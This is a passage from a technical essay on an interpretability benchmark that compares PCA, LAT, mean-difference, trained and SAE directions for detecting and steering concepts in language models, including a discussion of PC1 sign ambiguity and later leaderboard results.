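Wrong signs would also hurt steering, because the best multipliers Wu and colleagues report are all positive. But signs can't explain all of the gap in steering. Suppose 26% of LAT's vectors were reversed and scored zero. The other 74% would have averaged 0.172, well below the mean difference's 0.239. If the reversed vectors scored above zero, the average for the others would be even lower.

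Vector length is less of a concern here than in Im and Li's experiment. Wu and colleagues scaled each direction's steering strength by its largest activation on the detection data, then chose the multiplier on one set of instructions and scored the result on another. A direction of length 1 could therefore produce more than tiny changes.

Anyone with the benchmark's data could easily settle the sign question. All the training texts have labels, so each PC1 can be given the sign that makes its dot product with the mean difference positive. Recomputing the AUROCs with these signs would show how often PC1 had found a useful line.

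### Later readings of the benchmark

Wu and colleagues applied the mean difference and ReFT-r1, but not LAT or PCA, to a list of 16,000 concepts, as replacements for SAEs. Later work on the benchmark has mostly tried to train better vectors. By November 2025, Stanford NLP's leaderboard listed a score of 0.720 for RePS, which also trains a single direction, and 0.917 for HyperSteer. HyperSteer's average covers only layer 20 of each model, where prompting scored 0.903, so the two were nearly equal. The scores for LAT and PCA had not changed.

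The mean difference was the best of the simple estimates, and it uses the labels well for detection. For steering, training a single direction uses them much better. Trained directions scored more than twice as high as the mean difference on steering, and the one trained with RePS scored three times as high.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, cites the benchmark as evidence that PCA does worse than most baselines, including SAEs. This is accurate for the row labelled PCA, which did worse than SAEs at both detection and steering. LAT, which also uses a principal component, was slightly better than SAEs at detection and worse at steering. The benchmark did not include PC1 of matched pairs, so it does not support extending the review's claim to that method.

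Barez and colleagues say that PCA can beat SAEs in some localisation settings, citing a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues (2025). Localisation means finding where a model stores a variable used in a computation, such as the carried digit in a sum. A researcher can use many principal components for this, and the relevant one need not be the first. Good localisation results can therefore show that principal components are useful coordinates for activations without showing that PC1 is the direction of a chosen concept. Barez and colleagues also conclude that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels, even at localisation.

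Labels also matter for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs because it relied on feature descriptions written by language models. They instead matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

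Features chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting. The comparison is imperfect because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Still, the result suggests that an unsupervised method can find useful directions and yet score badly because nobody used labels to select them.

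The same could be true of PCA. LAT takes the first component whether or not it separates positive from negative texts, and in these data the concept may often have been the second or third component. With 144 labelled texts per concept, a researcher could compute the first ten components, score each one on the labels and keep the best. PCA would then depend on labels, and the natural baseline would be the mean difference, which uses the same labels.
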